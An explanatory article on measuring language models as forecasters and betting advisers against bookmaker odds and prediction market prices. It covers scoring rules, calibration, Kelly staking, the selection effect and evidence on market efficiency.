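# Language Models as Forecasters and Betting Advisers, Measured Against Prediction Markets

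## Market prices, bookmaker odds and how a probability forecast is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state a probability for almost any future event, including football results, elections and central bank decisions on interest rates. Many of these events already have published bookmaker odds or a price on a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Odds and prices both correspond to probabilities, so researchers can use them to measure how well a model forecasts.

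People also ask chatbots who will win a match and whether to bet on it. Answering requires judging how likely each result is, whether the price on offer is good given that likelihood, and whether this person should bet at all. A chatbot can get the likelihood right and still give bad advice. If the home side has a 55% chance of winning, a bet on it makes money on average at a price that implies a 50% chance and loses money on average at a price that implies 60%. *How event contract pricing works*, a guide from the US trading app Robinhood, advises customers to ask whether the current price already reflects what they think will happen.

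Whether to bet at all depends on the person. Kalshi, a US prediction market, warns in its guide to prices that trading "may not be appropriate for all" and tells readers to consider their experience and financial resources. A better forecast doesn't help with this, because someone betting their rent money can't afford to lose it whether the true chance of winning is 55% or 60%.

### From a price to a probability

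The simplest prediction market contract is binary, paying $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%. The buyer risks 62 cents to gain 38, and over many such purchases breaks even (before fees) if the events happen 62% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes how trading keeps the price near what traders believe. Traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and those who think it is less likely have a reason to sell, which pushes it down.

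The $1 payout comes from the traders. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* explains that the exchange matches a buyer of "Yes" with a buyer of "No". If Yes costs 70 cents and No costs 30, the two buyers together put up the $1 that one of them will collect. The two prices often add up to slightly more or less than $1 because of fees, thin trading and the gap between buying and selling prices, so researchers rescale them to sum to one. This is why the implied probability is only "about" 62%. Even when 90-cent contracts are priced correctly, one in ten pays nothing.

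Bookmakers express the same information as odds. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) defines decimal odds as the number that multiplies a winning stake, so £10 at odds of 2.00 returns £20, including the original £10. The implied probability is one divided by the odds, so a contract at 62 cents corresponds to decimal odds of about 1.61.

A bookmaker's implied probabilities usually add up to more than 100%. Take a football match with odds of 2.00 on the home side, 3.60 on the draw and 4.00 on the away side:

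| Result | Decimal odds | Implied probability | Divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 2.00 | 50.0% | 48.6% |
| Draw | 3.60 | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Away win | 4.00 | 25.0% | 24.3% |
| Sum | | 102.8% | 100% (before rounding) |

The excess over 100%, here 2.8 points, is the overround, and it is the bookmaker's margin. A bettor who wanted to collect exactly £100 whatever happened would have to stake £50 on the home side, £27.78 on the draw and £25 on the away side, or £102.78 in all. (Usage varies. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, apply the word "overround" to the whole sum.)

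Dividing each implied probability by their sum removes the overround, assuming the bookmaker takes the same margin on every outcome. Under this assumption, Hegarty and Whelan set probability times odds equal to the same constant for every outcome. That constant is the average payout per unit staked. Since the probabilities must also sum to one, the equations have only one solution. In the example the constant is 1/1.028, or 0.973, so a bettor loses an average of 2.7p per pound staked, whichever result they back.

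Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, call this the most common conversion but object to its assumption, because bettors tend to lose more on outsiders than on favourites. Other methods spread the margin unevenly. The power method raises all the implied probabilities to the same power, chosen so that they sum to one. Shin's method starts from a model in which some bettors have inside information. On the odds above, the power method gives 49.1%, 26.8% and 24.1%, which is half a percentage point more for the favourite than simple division gives. The difference is too small to matter to most readers of a forecast, but it can matter to a researcher who reports that a model narrowly beat the bookmakers, because part of the gap may come from the conversion.

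### Scoring the forecast

Grading a forecaster by how often the outcome it rated more likely happened discards most of the information in a probability. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, point out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 amount to the same yes-or-no prediction despite very different levels of confidence. Anyone deciding how much to stake needs to know how confident the forecast is.

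*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both are predicting Yes, so both are right 60% of the time, and counting correct answers gives them the same score.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Alice, who forecasts 60%, scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 when the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 when it does not. If such events happen 60% of the time, her expected score is 0.24. Bob, who forecasts 100%, scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it does not, for an expected score of 0.40. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so Bob does far worse than that person even though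 he picks the right side more often than not.

A little algebra shows where Bob's extra 0.16 comes from. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. For a 60% event it is 0.24. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the forecaster's error, and for Bob it is 0.4², or 0.16. This error is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory.

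Plausible-looking scores can reward forecasters for exaggerating instead of reporting the probability they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus describes a rule that gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred. Under that rule, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will land on six earns 0.72 on average by honestly answering 17%, but 0.80 by answering 5%. The meteorologist Glenn Brier designed his score to prevent this. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat it with unjustified zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself".

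Log loss is the other common proper score. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 60% gives a loss of 0.51, a forecast of 1% gives 4.6, and a forecast of 0% gives an infinite loss. In Metaculus' illustration, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% reduces the loss by 0.009 if the event happens and increases it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus therefore accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

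An infinite penalty may sound like a defect. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, answers that it is sometimes accurate, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome is bankrupt and out of the game. (Log loss is also the score most closely tied to Kelly staking, a rule for sizing bets.)

The Brier score and log loss differ most near 0% and 100%. A forecast of 45% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, and so does a forecast of 1% when the true probability is 6%. Under log loss, the second error adds about twelve times as much as the first. Markets on questions with many candidates, such as who will win a tournament, consist largely of contracts that cost a few cents, so the choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher on those questions.

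When a match has three possible results, log loss and the Brier score can rank two forecasters differently even on a single match. In an example from MacKay, Brazil beat Ghana after one forecaster had given a Brazil win, a draw and a loss probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another had given them 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster has the better log loss, 0.60 against 0.69, because they gave the win a higher probability. The first has a slightly better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.20, because that score also depends on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability between the results that did not occur. MacKay finds this "rather unfair". The problem does not arise with binary contracts, which have only two outcomes.

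Papers also differ in the scale they use for the Brier score. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every outcome, so on a yes-or-no question it gives twice the score of the modern formula and runs from 0 to 2.

### Calibration and the base rate

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It can't be checked from a single forecast, so a researcher groups forecasts with similar probabilities, such as those near 70%, and counts how many of the events occurred. If about 70% did, and the other groups match too, the forecaster is well calibrated. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency across the groups.

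Good calibration doesn't make a forecast informative. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve Yes. One forecaster answers 30% every time. Another splits the questions into two groups of 50 and answers 10% for the first group, where 5 resolve Yes, and 50% for the second, where 25 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second forecaster has a lower (better) Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, because it separated the more likely events from the less likely ones.

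In a standard breakdown, the Brier score equals *reliability* (the squared calibration error) minus *resolution* (how far the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones) plus *uncertainty* (how evenly the outcomes split between Yes and No). In the example, both forecasters have an uncertainty of 0.21 and a reliability of zero, but resolution is zero for the first and 0.04 for the second.

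The forecaster who always answered 30% was using the base rate, the share of a set of questions that resolve Yes. Li and colleagues use it as a minimum standard because it ignores the content of every question. This standard can be hard to meet. If only 10% of the questions in a test resolve Yes, a constant forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09, much better than the 0.25 of a constant 50%. A Brier score is therefore little evidence of skill unless the reader also knows what the base rate would have scored on the same questions.

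The comparison involves a little hindsight, because researchers calculate the exact base rate after the questions resolve. A forecaster has to estimate it beforehand from past records, as Brier noted for weather.

### The market baseline and superforecasters

A forecaster that beats the base rate has extracted some information from the questions, but it may not know anything other people have missed. To test for that, Yang and colleagues use a market baseline, an artificial forecaster that always reports the market's implied probability, and score it exactly like a model. The price has to come from the same moment as the model's forecast. An event can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled hours before it resolves, so comparing a model's Monday forecast with Friday's price would be unfair to the model.

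The market baseline should be hard to beat, because traders lose money when they are wrong. Anyone with better information can profit by trading on it, which moves the price towards what they know. Traders can also use polls, expert opinions, published statistical models and the forecasts of language models. Levy treats the prices of heavily traded markets as the best available stand-in for true probabilities, which nobody can observe. That is a working assumption, and prices have known biases, but it explains why matching the market is a respectable result. Betting at a profit is harder still, because a bettor's advantage has to exceed the bookmaker's margin or the exchange's fees.

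The mathematics department at the University of York runs a forecasting contest for football tournaments. MacKay recalls leading the first one with a few games to go and switching to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. These turned out to be almost exactly the probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along.

Some studies compare models with people instead, and the usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, six teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions, and the winner was the Good Judgment Project,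 in which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led thousands of online volunteers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* recounts that the project put its top 2% of performers into elite teams after the first year.

Some of that 2% must have been lucky, and their accuracy should have fallen the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the group nonetheless stayed highly accurate for two more years. By then its members were also working together in teams, so their later record reflects teamwork as well as individual talent.

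## From a probability to a bet: expected value, edge and stake size

A bettor who trusts a probability estimate still has to decide whether the price is good enough and how much money to stake. Short formulas can be used for both decisions, but they depend on the probability being right, and a small error in it can turn a profitable bet into a losing one.

### Expected value and edge

Suppose a contract costs *c* dollars and pays $1 if an event happens. One dollar buys 1/*c* contracts, and if the event has probability *p*, these pay back *p*/*c* dollars on average. Subtracting the dollar staked gives the expected value, the average profit per dollar:

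$$\text{expected value} = \frac{p}{c} - 1.$$

Decimal odds equal 1/*c*, so a bettor facing a bookmaker calculates the expected return by multiplying the probability by the odds and subtracting one. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) gives the example of a bet at odds of 2.00 on an outcome with a 75% chance, which earns 50% of the stake on average.

The more likely outcome can be the worse bet. A favourite with a 70% chance of winning, at a price of 75 cents, has an expected value of 0.70/0.75 − 1, or −6.7%. An outsider with a 15% chance, at 10 cents, has an expected value of +50%. Someone who bets $1 on each of 100 such favourites wins about 70 bets but loses about $6.67 overall, while someone who bets the same way on outsiders wins about 15 and makes about $50. How often a bettor wins is therefore a poor measure of how well they bet. The outsider strategy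 is also hard to stick to, because there is a 20% chance that the first ten bets all lose.

Betting against a team can be sensible even when that team will probably win. If a "No" contract costs 25 cents and has a 30% chance of paying $1, its expected profit is 5 cents, or 20% of the stake.

A bettor has an edge when the true probability is higher than the price implies. To measure its size, *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an automated trading agent for prediction markets, starts from the difference *p* − *c*, while Yang and colleagues use the ratio *p*/*c*. The outsider and a 55% chance at 50 cents both have an edge of five percentage points, but their expected values are 50% and 10% respectively. Readers therefore need the price to judge a model's reported "five-point edge".

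A bet's expected value depends on the odds the bettor is offered, which include the bookmaker's margin. At odds of 2.00 on the home side, the implied probability was 50%, or 48.6% after removing the margin. A model's estimate of 49.5% is higher than the bookmaker's, but even if it is correct, the bet loses 1% of the stake on average.

### How much to stake

A positive expected value doesn't determine how much to bet. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) point out in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that staking everything on a favourable bet maximises expected profit, but the probability of bankruptcy approaches one as such bets are repeated. Small fixed stakes avoid this but give up the chance to compound winnings.

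Kelly staking, which John Kelly published in 1956, balances growth against this danger by staking the fraction of the bettor's money that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm matters because gains and losses multiply. A bettor who gains 50% and then loses 50% ends up with 75% of the original money, even though the average change is zero. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the average logarithmic change per bet gives the long-run growth rate.

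Let the bettor stake a fraction *f* of their money on a contract at price *c*. If they win, each dollar staked brings a profit of (1 − *c*)/*c*. If they lose, they keep 1 − *f* of what they had. The expected logarithmic growth is

$$p\,\ln\!\left(1+f\,\frac{1-c}{c}\right)+(1-p)\,\ln(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero and solving gives the Kelly fraction:

$$f^{*}=\frac{p-c}{1-c}.$$

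For the outsider, this fraction is (0.15 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 5.6% of the bettor's money. A win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.944, so expected logarithmic growth is about 1.2% per bet. If *p* is below *c*, the fraction is negative and the bettor should skip the contract or consider buying "No".

Staking much more than this is worse than staking nothing. If a bettor puts three times the Kelly fraction on the same outsider, 16.7% of their money each time, their wealth typically shrinks by about 1.8% per bet, even though each bet has an expected value of +50%. The average wealth across many such bettors rises because a lucky few become very rich, while most gradually lose nearly all their money.

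### When the probability is wrong

Suppose the bettor still believes the outsider has a 15% chance, but the true chance is 8%. The expected value is 0.08/0.10 − 1, or −20%. The Kelly stake, calculated from the wrong probability, is still 5.6% of the bettor's money, and wealth shrinks by about 2% per bet. A bettor who wins the expected eight of 100 bets has 13% of the original money left.

The usual protection is fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed share of what the formula recommends. The table shows logarithmic growth per bet for someone who believes the chance is 15% and pays 10 cents.

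| True chance | Expected value | Growth with full Kelly | Growth with quarter Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +50% | +1.2% | +0.6% |
| 12% | +20% | −0.2% | +0.2% |
| 10% | 0% | −1.1% | −0.1% |
| 8% | −20% | −2.0% | −0.3% |

Compared with full Kelly, quarter Kelly keeps nearly half the growth if the belief is correct and avoids more than four-fifths of the loss if the true chance is 8%. At 12%, the bettor has a large edge, but full Kelly still loses money because the stake is too large.

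*Beyond Forecasting* uses quarter Kelly because the agent's probability is itself an estimate. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) simulates bets based on thousands of AI forecasts. Full Kelly performed particularly badly, which the researchers attribute to its sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities.

Fractional Kelly also has a second interpretation. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a share λ of the Kelly fraction is exactly the same as full Kelly with a revised probability:

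$$p' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)c.$$

A quarter-Kelly bettor on the outsider acts as if the chance were 11.25%, a quarter of the way from the price to their own estimate. In the paper's simple statistical model, quarter-Kelly suits a bettor who thinks the price reflects three times as much evidence as they have. A rational bettor facing only rational opponents should set λ to zero and not bet, because the price would already be at least as informative as their own belief. People trade anyway, so at least some of them must think their own estimates are better than the price.

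### The growth identity

The link between Kelly staking and log loss comes from how a Kelly bettor's wealth changes. If the event happens, wealth is multiplied by *p*/*c*, and if it doesn't, by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*). With a true chance of *t*, the expected logarithmic growth is therefore

$$t\,\ln\frac{p}{c}+(1-t)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-c}=D(t\,\|\,c)-D(t\,\|\,p).$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a forecast is from the truth. It equals the extra log loss a forecaster expects from reporting something other than the true chance. The identity means that growth equals the market's divergence from the truth minus the model's. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form. For the outsider with a true chance of 8%, the market's divergence is 0.0024 and the bettor's is 0.0225, which gives the loss of 2% per bet.

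A version of this result applies to actual outcomes and can be used without knowing the true chances. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that after any series of bets, a Kelly bettor's money equals the starting amount multiplied by *e* to the power of *d*, where *d* is the market's total log loss minus the bettor's. A model whose log loss averages 0.01 less than the market's over 100 bets would multiply its user's money by about 2.7.

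Real bettors rarely meet the conditions for this. The two sides of the contract must together cost exactly $1, with no overround or fees. The bettor must bet the full Kelly stake on every question, get the money back before the next bet, and buy any amount without moving the price. A model with a slightly lower log loss than the market may therefore lose money at a bookmaker.

The identity also applies only to log loss. Gu and colleagues construct an event with three outcomes whose true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster has the better expected Brier score, but a Kelly bettor who follows it loses 28% of their money on average, because it gave only 4% to the most likely outcome. Log loss penalizes that error heavily, so it ranks the market first, as the identity requires.

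### How a worse forecast can earn more

A forecaster can also have a worse Brier score than a rival and make more money. In an appendix to the Prophet Arena paper, Yang and colleagues imagine an event with a true chance of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. Model A forecasts 45% and model B forecasts 90%. A is closer to the true chance, so it has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33. But A's forecast is below the price, so its user buys "No" and loses an average of 10 cents per contract, while B's user buys "Yes" and gains an average of 10 cents.

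A bettor who always buys one contract only needs the forecast to fall on the correct side of the price, so B is the better adviser and its exaggeration does not reduce the profit. B is the more dangerous adviser for someone who sizes bets by its confidence. Kelly staking would put 80% of the bettor's money on B's advice each time, and wealth would shrink by about 25% per bet. A's user would stake only 10% on the wrong side and lose money far more slowly.

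Gu and colleagues explain the general pattern with a staking rule based on the Brier score. The bettor buys contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, specifically 2(*p* − *c*) of them, with a negative number meaning "No" contracts. If the price doesn't move, the expected profit is

$$2(p-c)(t-c)=\big[(c-t)^2-(p-t)^2\big]+(p-c)^2.$$

The expression in square brackets is the model's accuracy advantage over the market, measured by the Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement between model and market, which is never negative. For B, the accuracy term is −0.08 and the disagreement term is 0.16, so the profit is 8 cents. A model that beats the market on expected Brier score therefore makes money on average under this rule, before costs, while a less accurate model may or may not.

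In simulations by Gu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with one prompt was less accurate than the market but earned a 16.8% return on the money spent. The accuracy term lowered the return by 15.4 percentage points, and the disagreement term raised it by 32.2. With another prompt, the return was too small to distinguish from zero, and most of the 18 models studied lost money. Disagreeing with the market is not enough to make a profitable strategy, since a random forecaster also disagrees with it constantly.

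Hubáček and Šír reach a similar conclusion from the bookmaker's position. A bookmaker has to quote a price on every match, whereas a bettor chooses which prices to accept, so the same error costs them different amounts. Hubáček and Šír argue that a model less accurate than the market can make a profit if its errors have little correlation with the market's. They propose training models to reduce that correlation, since a model that copies the bookmaker's mistakes will never find them. The bookmaker's margin makes small mistakes unprofitable to exploit.

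### The selection effect

A bettor who uses a model's estimates to choose bets also tends to pick those where the model overestimates the chance of winning. For example, in a series of tennis matches, each player might always have a 50% chance of winning and a contract price of 50 cents, while a model puts the first player's chance at 40% or 60% at random. Its user bets on whichever player the model gives a 60% chance. Every bet then appears to have an expected value of +20%, but the true expected value is always zero.

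The model has no overall bias, since its forecasts for each player average 50%. Its errors still don't cancel out, because the user only bets on the player whose chances the model has overestimated. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. With full Kelly staking, the user would bet 20% of their money on each match and lose about 2% per bet, even at these fair prices.

The result is worse with a bookmaker. Grady and colleagues put the overround in their football betting data at about 5.3%. Split evenly between two players, that raises each implied probability from 50% to 52.65%. The model's 60% estimate then implies an expected profit of 0.60/0.5265 − 1, or 14%, but if the true probability is 50%, its user loses 5% on average.

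A model with some real knowledge may still lose money. Suppose that in 10 out of 100 matches the first player's chance really is 60%, and the model estimates it correctly. In the other 90 it errs as before, so it estimates 60% in about 45 of them. The first player wins 51.8% of the 55 matches with a 60% estimate. The apparent expected value of 20% is really 3.6%, and the overround turns it into a loss of 1.6%.

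Large disagreements between a model and the market deserve the most suspicion, because a good market price is seldom wrong by much, while a model's estimate may be. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four AI agents made all their profit on bets that agreed with the market. Returns on bets against it ranged from −24% to +33%, and the only positive return was Grok's, on five bets. Claude cited the market in every forecast but bet against it 58% of the time, tended to stake more on those bets, and was the only agent to lose money overall. The tournament has only 104 matches, so luck could account for much of the difference between agents, but the selection effect would produce the same pattern.

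### Blending the model with the price

A bettor can reduce the selection effect by treating the price as evidence before looking for an edge. The best-known example is William Benter's computer betting system for horse racing in Hong Kong. *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008) describes a statistical technique for combining a model based on facts about the horses with the probabilities implied by the public's bets.

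The technique belongs to the logit family. In a simple version, the combined probability for each horse is proportional to

$$m^{\alpha}\,c^{\beta},$$

where *m* is the model's probability, *c* is the public's, and past races determine the weights α and β. If the model adds nothing to the public's estimate, its weight comes out near zero. The tennis model above would get no weight at all, the combined probability would equal the price, and every apparent edge would vanish. A model that knows something the public has missed keeps some weight, and its user bets only where a difference remains after the blending.

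Fractional Kelly also moves the bettor's probability towards the market price, as the formula for the revised probability showed, but the bettor usually chooses the fraction by rule of thumb, whereas Benter estimated his weights from past results. According to Grady and colleagues, Benter also used fractional Kelly to reduce the remaining sensitivity to error, and limited his stakes because large bets moved the odds.

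### Fees and moving prices

*Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) leaves out fees and other costs, as most textbook treatments do. On an exchange, the first cost is the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices. Gu and colleagues' rule is to buy a contract only if its probability is above its price. If "Yes" costs 52 cents and "No" costs 51, that means buying "Yes" only if its probability is above 52% and "No" only if the probability of "Yes" is below 49%. A bettor who puts the chance of "Yes" at 50% should buy neither.

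Fees widen this gap. In a 26-day trial with real money on Kalshi, Gu and colleagues' trading agent paid $26.31 in fees on 2,657 contracts, or about one cent each. The fees came to 13% of the agent's initial $200. The agent still finished with $360.67, a return of 80%, although the figure falls to 24% without the three best and three worst trades. A one-cent cost matters most for cheap contracts, and would cut the outsider's expected value from 50% to 36%.

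Large orders have a further cost because each price applies to a limited number of contracts. Suppose sellers offer 100 contracts on the outsider at 10 cents, 200 at 12 cents and 300 at 15 cents. Buying the first 300 costs $34, which is $4 more than they would cost at the opening price, and brings an expected profit of $11. Buying the remaining 300 costs another $45 and pays back $45 on average, so it adds risk but no expected profit. The buyer therefore has to compare the probability with the price of the last contract rather than the average price.

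Some older prediction markets use an automated market maker, a formula that sets the price and raises it as people buy. Gu and colleagues show that a bettor there who buys until the price matches their forecast pays an extra cost exactly equal to the disagreement term. The bettor's expected profit then equals their accuracy advantage, so a less accurate model can't expect to profit this way. On Kalshi and Polymarket, another large prediction market, the extra cost depends on how many contracts other traders are offering. In the example above, the Kelly formula recommends that a bettor with $100,000 put about $5,600 on the outsider, but only $34 of that would buy contracts for less than they are worth.

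## How accurate market prices are: evidence from market-efficiency studies

Economists call a betting market efficient if nobody can use public information to make a profit after costs. Prices in an efficient market can still be wrong, as long as the errors are too small to exploit profitably. For example, according to *Market efficiency and the Greek fixed-odds betting market* (2021), the football odds that the Greek bookmaker OPAP offered from 2016 to 2019 were biased, but bettors could not have profited from the bias.

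Pricing errors too small to bet on profitably still matter when researchers compare language models with market prices, because a model can score better than the market by avoiding those errors.

### Whether a price is a probability

When traders disagree about how likely an event is, the market price need not equal their average estimate of its probability, as Manski (2004) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. In Manski's model, traders have fixed budgets and care only about expected profit, so they spend everything on "Yes" if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and everything on "No" otherwise.

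Suppose "Yes" costs 75 cents and "No" costs 25. A dollar buys three times as many "No" contracts as "Yes" contracts, and every "Yes" needs a "No" to match it, so three-quarters of the money must be on "Yes". If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price reveals only that 75% of traders put the chance above 75%. Their average belief could be almost anything between 56% and 94%. It is near the bottom of that range if the "Yes" buyers all put the chance just above 75% and the "No" buyers put it near zero. It is near the top if the "Yes" buyers are certain and the "No" buyers put the chance just below 75%. For a price *c*, the limits are

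$$c^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2c-c^2.$$

This wide range depends on traders betting everything they have. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replaced them with traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes them Kelly bettors. A trader with wealth *w* who believes the chance is *q* then buys

$$\frac{w\,(q-c)}{c\,(1-c)}$$

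contracts, with a negative number meaning "No". Purchases of "Yes" and "No" have to match, so these amounts must add up to zero across all traders. If wealth is unrelated to belief, this happens only when *c* equals the average of *q*, so the price is exactly the average belief. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is an average weighted by wealth. That may be an improvement, since traders with a record of being right tend to get richer.

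Wolfers and Zitzewitz also calculated prices for traders with other attitudes to risk. When traders' beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief. The gap was larger when traders disagreed more and when the price was close to zero or a dollar. Traders who took more risk than Kelly bettors pulled prices towards 50 cents.

A price could match the average belief exactly and still be a bad forecast if the average trader is wrong. For this reason, the economics blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) argues that Manski's objection is irrelevant. Supporters of prediction markets claim that prices predict events well, and Manski did not show that any other way of combining traders' information predicts better, though he did suggest asking people for their probabilities directly, perhaps with payments based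 on a proper scoring rule. Exchanges now publish enough trades to test whether prices predict well.

### Calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025. Le divided the trades by subject, time to resolution and size, and fitted a curve to each group:

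$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here *c* is the price and *p* is the chance that the event happens. Prices are perfectly calibrated if *a* is zero and the slope *b* is one. When *a* is zero, a slope above one means prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply and outsiders win less often. A slope below one means prices are too extreme.

The table converts a price of 70 cents into a probability using Le's slopes for Kalshi. It leaves out the constant *a*, so the figures are illustrations rather than exact corrections.

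| Subject | Under 1 hour to resolution | 1–2 days | 2 days–1 week | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 74% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 73% | 76% |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon, and Le found the same pattern on Polymarket. Weather prices in the last two days were too far from 50%. A second method, whose only assumption about the curve is that higher prices mean higher chances, gave similar results. It converted a 75-cent price to a probability of 89% in politics and 69% in weather.

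Le suggests that weather traders overreact to forecasts, and that committed supporters on both sides of an election keep political prices near the middle, but could not test either explanation with the data. In political markets on Kalshi, the slope also varied with trade size. It was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts, even though people who bet more might be expected to be better informed. The difference was not reliable on Polymarket, and there was no such pattern in sport.

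The number of trades exaggerates how much evidence there is. A million trades on the same election share one outcome, so they are closer to one observation than to a million. Allowing for this made Le's standard errors about 50 times larger, and roughly half of the variation in slopes between groups could be noise. The finding that political prices are too close to 50% still held, but the 83% in the table is much less certain than it would be if the 353 million trades were independent.

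Political prices had a better Brier score than sports prices, 0.119 against 0.185, despite a much larger calibration error. The Brier score also rewards separating likely events from unlikely ones, which political prices did far better, with a resolution of 0.147 against 0.063 for sport. Comparing Brier scores across subjects is therefore a poor way to tell where the market is easiest to improve on.

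Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that Kalshi's prices for sports contracts were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not in its last ten minutes. By then the relationship between price and outcome looked like a step, with cheap contracts winning less often than their prices implied and expensive ones more often. Moshrefi attributes this to traders on the losing side buying insurance. Parlays, which pay only if every one of several results happens, carried an extra markup even when the prices of the individual results were accurate.

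### The favourite-longshot bias

Bets on longshots tend to earn lower returns than bets on favourites. Economists have documented this favourite-longshot bias in betting markets since the 1940s. They have proposed many explanations, including that bettors overestimate small probabilities or enjoy the chance of a big win.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) looked for the bias in 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 in *Makers and Takers*. They recorded the last price before each market closed and, where possible, daily prices for up to ten days before that. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

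A small pricing error can cause a large percentage loss on a cheap contract. If a 5-cent "Yes" contract wins 3% of the time, its buyer loses 40% on average, while the buyer of the matching 95-cent "No" contract gains about 2%. The loss and the gain are both two cents, so they cancel out in money, but the two percentages average −19%. This is how Bürgi and colleagues can report an average return of about −20% before fees on an exchange where traders only pass money to each other.

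Returns also depended on how people traded. On Kalshi, a "maker" posts an offer and a "taker" accepts it. Makers lost an average of 9.6% per contract and takers lost 31.5%, after fees, which only takers paid at the time. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned an average of 2.6%. In the researchers' model, takers have more extreme beliefs, so they would rather accept a worse price than risk missing the trade. Makers do worse than these averages suggest if their offers go unmatched, or if someone with fresh news accepts an offer before they can cancel it.

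Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, lose money to better-informed traders. They recover it from other traders, because those traders buy too much "Yes" in markets that mostly resolve "No".

Bürgi and colleagues divided contracts into five groups by trading volume and found the bias in every group, although it was strongest in the group with the least trading. The bias was weaker in 2025 than in most earlier years, which may mean that Kalshi's traders are learning.

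Polymarket's record is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades up to March 2026 and calculated returns before fees. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.8%.

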